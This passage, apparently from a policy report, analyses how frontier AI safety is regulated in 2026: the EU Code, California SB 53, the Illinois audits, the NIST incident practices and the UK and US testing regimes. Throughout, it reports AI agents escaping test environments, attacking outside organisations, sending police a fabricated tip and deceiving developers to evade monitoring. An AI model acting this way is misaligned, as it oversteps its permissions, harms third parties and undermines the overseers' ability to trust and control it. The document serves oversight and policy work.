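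On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. Officials had learned of some cases from the press, and companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

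Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluations and adversarial tests but does not mention outside testers. The explicit rule, with its two exceptions, is in the Code. If the Commission adopts Virkkunen's view in a formal decision, a voluntary item will in effect become a legal requirement, and Meta will have to meet it too.

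No such decision is known as of early November 2026. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August questions, and Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible.

### Objections from both sides

Industry's complaint about cost has some basis, since the drafters acknowledge that assessing systemic risk takes significant time and money. They reply that they wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Smaller companies can write shorter reports, and no company has to repeat assessments that are still valid. Much of the work was also not new. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, went through the third draft measure by measure and collected relevant passages from leading companies' own documents. A company that already has a written policy on a measure will find it harder to call that measure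 unreasonable, though the policy doesn't prove that the company was already doing the work.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria, because otherwise a company well behind the frontier could face duties designed for OpenAI and Google.

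The industry has a stronger case on legal uncertainty. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which is still vague. It also often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. This is consistent with Judge Hand's refusal to let a whole trade set its own standard, but a company can't be sure that it has met a standard that rises whenever its competitors catch up. The drafters answer that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to issue guidance in between. Their answer is reasonable only if the Commission issues that guidance.

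The main objection from the other side is that developers set their own thresholds. A company can set its highest risk tier so high that no model will reach it soon, then declare every release acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code leaves providers considerable discretion and that industry helped to shape it. Defenders can reply that nobody yet knows how to set the correct threshold for, say, help with hacking, and that a company must justify its tiers to a regulator that sees the unredacted documents and can run its own tests. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could choose equally convenient thresholds without having to defend them to anyone who can fine it.

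The strength of this reply depends on the AI Office. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and called for much higher pay to attract technical experts, because Britain's AI Security Institute was recruiting from the same small group. Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. There is some evidence against his view, since the Commission sent its first questions within a month of gaining its powers, but it has not yet ordered a developer to change or withdraw a model.

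## State laws that refer to outside standards and to developers' own frameworks

American states' lists for frontier models are much shorter than the EU's Code. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and California and Illinois penalise developers that break their own frameworks. Texas gives companies a legal defence if they follow the NIST framework or a similar outside standard. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

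In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, after objections from the technology industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor, then recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 1047 had originally included outside audits, but SB 53 left them out.

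### What a large developer has to publish

SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists ten topics that a large developer's framework has to address:

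1. How the company uses national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. The thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. The safeguards that follow from those assessments
4. The review of assessments and safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself
5. The use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updates to the framework
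7. The security of unreleased model weights
8. The response to serious incidents
9. Internal governance
10. Risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

An outsider can easily check whether a framework addresses all ten topics. However, the company only has to describe "how" it approaches each one, so the list prescribes topics to discuss more than steps to take. A developer could arguably cover the fifth topic by writing that it consults outside testers whenever it sees a need. Similarly, the first topic requires the company to explain publicly what it does about standards such as the NIST framework, but not to adopt them.

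The deadline for reporting on a new model is more definite. In 2025 some developers published system cards late or not at all. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently and in enough detail. Developers must now publish a report by the time they release a model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough, but publishing it after the release is a violation.

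The company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step while it helped them break into a hospital's network, the attack might not count. If the attack caused $100 million in damage and injured nobody, it would fall below the threshold even without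 human oversight.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

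OpenAI had earlier raised concerns about SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after its agents escaped from a test environment in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had identified a gap, because an agent that steals another company's data without hurting anyone fits poorly into the existing definition.

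### A duty as strong as the promise

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The law's key provision requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can enforce this requirement, by asking a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Vague wording is legally safer for developers, as it is with promises that the FTC might enforce. Suppose one developer promises to give outside evaluators 20 business days with every new frontier model before release, and another promises outside testing "as appropriate". If both release a model that no outsider has tested, the first has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

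The attorney general would face the same problem as the FTC in *LabMD*, since a judge can't use a vague framework to decide which side's expert is right. But unlike LabMD, which could complain that the FTC had not told it what to do, the developer wrote the unclear words itself and benefits from them.

SB 53 limits this tactic a little. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it carries out its framework, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. If the second developer's release report falsely claimed that outsiders had tested the model, the developer could face a penalty, however loose its original promise was.

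A developer can also change a promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it revised its framework and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. SB 53 did not prevent this. The act requires a large developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve either. The act's wording even seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its justification a few weeks later.

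There is a decent argument for letting developers weaken their own frameworks. Companies write these frameworks for models that do not exist yet, and some of their rules will turn out to be mistaken. If a state made every promise permanent, developers would promise less. But a pledge to pause is meant for the moment when keeping it becomes expensive, and it gives the public little protection if the company can drop it then. California could have required notice before a weaker version took effect, which would have given outsiders time to object.

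The penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the invented example based on Hand's formula, two weeks of outside testing cost a developer $15 million. If the developer's framework promised that testing and the developer released the model without it, the penalty for a single violation would be at most $1 million. The attorney general might count several violations, and breaking the framework could also be evidence in a negligence suit or help shareholders argue that directors had knowingly let the company break the law. The risk of such lawsuits probably matters more to a large developer than the penalty does.

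Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 includes no systematic check on compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does make tips more likely by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

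### Rewards for following an outside standard

According to Fryc, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives a company an affirmative defence if it complies with the NIST framework or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The company has to raise and prove this defence itself. Companies don't have to follow the NIST framework, but those that do are safer if Texas accuses them of violating the act.

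In an ordinary negligence case, the vagueness of the NIST framework makes it harder for an injured family to show that a company fell short. In Texas, the company has to show that it complied, which gives it a reason to keep good records, but the vagueness also makes it fairly easy to claim compliance.

Colorado's original AI Act required companies that use AI systems to have a risk management programme in line with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO 42001, or another recognised framework. Following one of these frameworks also gave developers and users of AI a defence against actions by the state's attorney general. A Colorado working group has since proposed a revision that would remove the references to outside standards. Montana's narrower law requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to consider outside standards when they write their risk management framework.

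Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would extend the Texan idea to product liability. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet with four parts:

- the uses for which it intends the system
- the datasets behind it
- the foreseeable risks and what the company did about them
- the results of red teaming and the steps taken to reduce the risks it found

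This would be a better checklist than a bare reference to NIST, because an official could at least check whether the company had submitted all four parts. The company would also gain more, because it would be protected against claims by people its product had injured. That makes the quality of the standard more important, but most of the bills Fryc surveyed leave open which standards qualify. New York's S 1169 is an exception, because it would let the attorney general designate them.

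### Illinois adds an auditor

By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had transparency laws for frontier developers. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in requiring developers to explain how they "handle" outside standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. It repeats California's ten topics almost word for word but is stricter in several respects.

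| Subject | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to have a framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

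The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and release reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for this, such as unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, explain how the auditor worked, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy, whereas the EU's AI Office receives a signatory's framework in full.

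Illinois has filled the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation saw in SB 53, because an outsider will examine the company's records every year, whether or not anything leaks. The auditor still can't do much about a weak promise. The audit mainly covers whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, so a company that promised little can pass easily. Annual audits could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company is more likely to be caught breaking a definite promise. They could also make frameworks more specific, if auditors refuse to approve wording they cannot test. The first audits are due in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of either effect.

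An Illinois act requires audits of AI developers, but it is unclear who will carry them out. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the act describes a profession that does not exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law, which suggests that neither expected the audits to be too burdensome to accept.

Auditors' independence is also a problem. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's warning that outside evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Illinois bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can pick a more agreeable one the next year. Facebook's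 privacy assessments failed badly even though an FTC order required them.

### What was left of California's certification bill

Meanwhile, California was considering SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that was originally meant to reward developers for having outside bodies certify their models. Its drafts took three different approaches to how much that certification would help a developer in court, for example if a hospital sued.

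| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the approval in the hospital's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence, so the developer does not have to pay |
| Later amendment | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the hospital can try to prove otherwise |
| Final text, September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit |

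The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the first version as civil immunity. A private organisation chosen by the attorney general would have certified models, so a lenient certifier could have deprived injured people of compensation. Under the second version, the hospital could still have won by showing that the certified model was carelessly tested. Lawmakers dropped both ideas, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

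Further amendments on 24 August 2026, shortly before the final vote, removed a proposed state commission on AI safety and an instruction to the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed these changes. Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and a company is not liable merely because it failed to meet a standard under the act. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of the act's phrase "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear, but says courts may count an audit in the company's favour.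 *Elledge* already allowed a similar use of safety guidelines, though the clause may make it easier to get an audit admitted as evidence.

Newsom signed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. Each report must state the audit's limits and whether the client followed its own safety standards, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

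California's two laws regulate the quality of an audit that a company chooses to buy, or that another law may require later. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan argues that the state cannot let the industry "grade its own homework", but the two laws still allow this because a developer can decline to hire an auditor.

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom moved the agency's deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organisations to 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. He also brought forward the deadline for the auditor registry, though Mondaq's article gives it as both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

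### After the first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published on 10 November, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers regulate a fast-moving technology too early, they may be stuck with bad rules, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better laws by letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the results, and giving officials some power to check.

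Singer and colleagues find that several dangers that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to prioritize. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step but says more should follow. It recommends stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and state preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might improve very quickly as a result.

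One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has since joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a direct interest in the subject. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and several of them would mean more work for developers.

The public can check very little of the evidence so far. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that large developers normally send the state every three months. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised overview until 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the frameworks and release reports but cannot count the incidents companies have reported under the act.

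On 18 November, without waiting for the overview, Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises them. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a verified way of shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement.

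Under SB 53, a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer obligations. The first of these proposals would add a state baseline, so every developer would have to meet at least the same minimum and could no longer avoid outside testing by leaving it out of its framework. The proposal may face resistance, because the legislature had removed state-set standards from SB 813 only weeks earlier. Most Californians agree with Newsom, at least on testing. In a Carnegie survey from the spring of 2026, about three-quarters of them said that the government should require tests of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The proposals are still recommendations, and for now SB 53 applies as Newsom signed it.

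### Federal efforts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI, as part of a push for one national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. As of late November 2026, no federal law is known to override SB 53, and Random Lengths News describes the federal government as leaving AI companies to police themselves.

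Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. He would accept SB 53 as a national standard, but Americans for Responsible Innovation would not, because the law has no systematic verification. The disagreement matters most to Illinois, whose annual audits could disappear before the first one took place if Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further.

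Federal rules could also replace parts of the state laws if the states agree. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Although federal guidance is usually not binding, a state could this way enforce it against a developer that opted in. Illinois has a similar provision, but there the federal document must also require equivalent outside audits.

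SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that buys a frontier model could therefore release the developer from some of its duties under the California law through the contract's terms, without a vote in Congress.

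## Government practice lists after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Without a general federal law on frontier models, federal agencies have mostly asked developers to act voluntarily. Their most detailed request is a list of ten practices, issued in October 2026 after accidents with AI agents that summer.

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article puts the real number above 80, but that is the tally of its writer, who co-founded a security company. About half the incidents affected outsiders, including the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July. One of Anthropic's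 models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI has since paused some training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage of use.

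### Who wrote the ten practices

On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". A recent executive order requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's centre for AI standards developed the document with a security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, a part of NIST's consortium that deals with AI agents, commented on it.

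The work began before the summer 2026 incidents. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to bring AI into existing guidance on incident response, and NIST held a workshop for this purpose on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In *AI Incident Management*, NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included false answers, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. None involved an agent attacking outsiders on its own initiative, which is the main subject of the October document. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents shaped the list.

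The practices also build on an older standard, NIST's Special Publication 800-61, on handling cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the standard to a 1991 publication. NIST issued the standard's third revision in 2025.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These rules may be implicit, so an event can qualify even if the company never told the agent not to interfere with other people's computers. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

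In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a system. According to an article in the National Law Review, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to do what it did. The following invented cases show why that word matters.

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An agent that should attack a practice network breaks into a real hospital instead | Control incident |
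| A safeguard stops the same agent just before it gets out | Near-miss |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Control incident, although nobody's computer was attacked |
| Criminals hide instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads them breaks into the hospital | Not a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent |
| Criminals tell a publicly available model to break into the hospital | Not a control incident, for the same reason |

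The definition fits some of Anthropic's incidents awkwardly. The company had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. If a model attacked a real company because it mistook that company for part of the exercise, one could argue that it was following instructions. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness created by human error, so a faulty set-up does not by itself rule out a control incident. A reviewer would have to compare what the operator told the model with what the model did.

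TechRadar criticises the exclusion of agents that adversaries have manipulated. The agencies have reason to exclude them, since existing guidance on cyberattacks already covers many such cases. But a hospital suffers the same damage whether or not an adversary manipulated the agent, and a developer could try to keep a failure from being labelled a control incident by blaming an unidentified adversary.

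In other respects, NIST's October definition is broader than those in binding law. It can cover an agent that copies another company's data without hurting anybody, a case that fits poorly under California's SB 53. NIST's working definition in May required harm, but the October one does not. It also comes with a term for near-misses, which do not by themselves require an incident report under the EU's Code.

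### What an outside reviewer could ask

The ten practices fall into five stages. A reviewer who wanted to know whether a developer had followed them could ask questions like these:

| Stage | Practices | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Did the company assess the risks before the test began? Was senior leadership satisfied with them, and is there a signed record? Did independent outsiders examine the company's precautions? |
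| Detect | 3 and 4 | Did the company define in advance what each agent was allowed to do? Did it check that its monitoring worked? |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Did it keep the evidence that investigators would need? Did people verify the key facts? Did the company find out whether similar agents were involved? |
| Recover | 7 | Did it confirm that its safeguards worked before restarting? Did it record the decision and the remaining risk it accepted? |
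| Report | 8 to 10 | Did it tell everyone whose systems were affected? Did it meet its legal duties to report? Did it offer its findings to the government and, where appropriate, the public? |

Several of these questions have a definite answer, such as whether a company has a dated record of its decision to restart. The practice on affected parties is also clearer than it might be, because it includes those the agent used only to reach its final target.

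The question about leadership is easy to check but less demanding than it looks. Under the document, leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk, but it sets no maximum, so a reckless board could meet the standard by signing every form. The document also allows one risk assessment to cover several test runs. This saves work, but people could dispute whether a later run was similar enough to the earlier ones.

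The practices ask companies to notify victims, and to inform the public as early as feasible, but the detailed account in the National Law Review gives no deadline in days for notifying victims. A reviewer could confirm that OpenAI eventually notified Australia, but would then have to argue about whether 84 days was too long. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a first report to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

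The list mainly covers the training and testing of agents. CISA describes its subject as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The list extends pre-deployment diligence to the dangers of testing itself, which most earlier lists treated only as a precaution. A developer could follow all ten practices and still sell a model that helps criminals. The intended readers also include outside testers who work for developers and, in effect, a body like the AI Security Institute.

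### The prediction that it will become a benchmark

NIST calls the document voluntary and says expressly that it is not legal or compliance guidance. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. But Frances Green, a lawyer, predicts in the National Law Review that it will probably become the benchmark for judging whether companies design and use AI reasonably. She expects its definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and pretrial requests for documents. Green is a member of a task force in NIST's AI consortium, so she knows the setting well but is not a detached observer. No court is known to have relied on the practices so far.

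The prediction could come true in a negligence case only if the list was published before the conduct at issue, as in *Elledge*. The ten practices came out after the summer's incidents, so a plaintiff could hardly use them to judge how developers had run those tests. They might still be relevant to what a company did afterwards, for example if it had not told a victim by the end of October.

An expert would also have to persuade the judge that the practices applied to the defendant. That should be easy if the defendant trains advanced agents, but harder if it is a bank that bought one, because the agencies say only that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The agencies also say that the list is not compliance guidance. That disclaimer would probably not keep the document out of evidence, but a jury might give the list less weight because of it.

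How much weight the list gets will depend partly on whether developers follow it. On 18 November, a month after the list appeared, OpenAI described its own procedure. It evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and monitors models in most settings inside and outside the company. If other developers publish similar accounts, an expert could argue that the listed practices are what careful companies already do. But OpenAI says only that its safety advisers "may" review the company's decisions, so a plaintiff could not show from this sentence alone that a missing review broke OpenAI's own rule.

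Causation could also be hard to prove. A missing risk assessment is a weak basis for a claim if leadership would have approved the test anyway. Late notice can make the consequences of a break-in worse, and the hospital could try to recover that added loss.

Contracts could give the list legal force sooner than a court judgment could. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on who must report an incident and what each supplier is responsible for, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A developer and its outside testers could write the ten practices into their contract and name someone to confirm that the test environment is what both sides think it is. Such a check might have exposed the misunderstanding in Anthropic's case before a test began.

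State law could also make the ten practices binding. If a large developer wrote in its safety framework that it follows them, California's SB 53 would oblige it to do so. A promise to "take them into account" would bind it much less. A sufficiently strict federal document can replace California's incident-reporting rules, but the list currently could not, because it lets companies decide whether to tell the government about control incidents. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

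NIST could also move some of the practices into SP 800-61, its established incident-response standard. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update the standard for AI and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This would reach incident-response teams in every organisation, whereas the October list is aimed at a few developers and testers. NIST has called the update a priority, but the earlier editions appeared in 2004, 2012 and 2025, and another gap of eight years or more would be too long for AI developers.

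Fear of lawsuits may undermine the list, because the evidence and incident reports that companies would keep and share under it could help a plaintiff. Green notes that the document does not cover legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and recommends having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but if companies keep their most candid reports privileged, other developers will learn less from them, and an outside auditor may get only a cautious summary.

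### Best practice from the UK's testing institute

On 12 October, four days before the American list appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute published a post called "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". The institute says the post gives its view of the challenges facing developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how it will work with industry and others to develop those practices. The post sets out an agenda for writing best practice, and a developer's lawyer could fairly argue that it was never meant as a finished standard.

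The institute's practices could still become part of a shared standard. The UK and Canada have agreed to work on compatible AI security standards and to pick priorities for common international ones, according to a government statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. If such a standard included the practices, a company in either country could follow one list that both governments recognised. Even without such a standard, an English court could consider the institute's published advice when judging what a responsible developer would have done, although the defendant's experts could say that professional opinion had not yet settled.

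The institute has more practical knowledge of how model tests go wrong than a regulator that had only read companies' frameworks would have. It tests models from several competing developers, and its engineers have dealt with an accident of their own. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during one of the institute's tests.

The UK AI Security Institute cannot approve or ban a model, and it tests models under voluntary agreements (Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The report relied on two anonymous sources, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, but the institute confirmed in a letter that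 no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He also acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

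In the same speech Narayan told developers not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but he left each company to decide what counts as adequate. His plans for incident reports were more concrete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government wants to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near-misses. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports only that the government is exploring changes to the bill. If Parliament passed them, some British organisations would be legally required to report the kinds of events that the American list asks developers to report voluntarily. It is not yet clear which organisations the duty would cover, and the most important developers are American.

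### The review under Executive Order 14409

The United States also reviews models before release, using criteria it has not published. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response to models that had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws that spring. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of access to a model, and an unsigned version would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

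The final order sets up a voluntary procedure, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes in detail:

1. A developer submits a model for evaluation.
2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model has passed a threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
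5. The government helps the developer choose those partners.

The order specifies that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies had met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

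Events while the agencies were still writing the framework give that label some support. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week period in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group. About 100 organisations had early access to models, under unpublished selection criteria. The shutdown came from an export-control order, which binds a company without its consent. A developer might therefore hesitate to refuse a request, but the shutdown is not evidence that the voluntary review can stop a release by itself. The Defense Department had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation.

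### Why a secret list cannot set a public standard

A secret list can delay a release because only the government and the developer have to act on it. The government says its review is unfinished, and the developer waits because it fears what might happen if it doesn't. Neither has to explain the criteria to anyone else, and the developer may not fully know them, since many of its staff have no security clearance.

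A public standard has to be usable by people who were not involved in the review. If criminals used a reviewed model to hack into a hospital's systems, the hospital's expert witness could not tell the jury which test a careful developer would have run. An insurer could not write the criteria into a policy, and a smaller developer could not copy them. A company could still advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and De Mooy sees this as one of the incentives to take part. But customers would learn very little from the claim, because they could not find out how hard the test was. The test also covers only hacking, so completing it would not show whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

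The court in *LabMD* would not enforce an order as vague as the FTC's, so a court could hardly punish a developer for falling below a classified threshold that the developer had no way of knowing. The government avoids this problem as long as it relies on requests and the framework stays voluntary.

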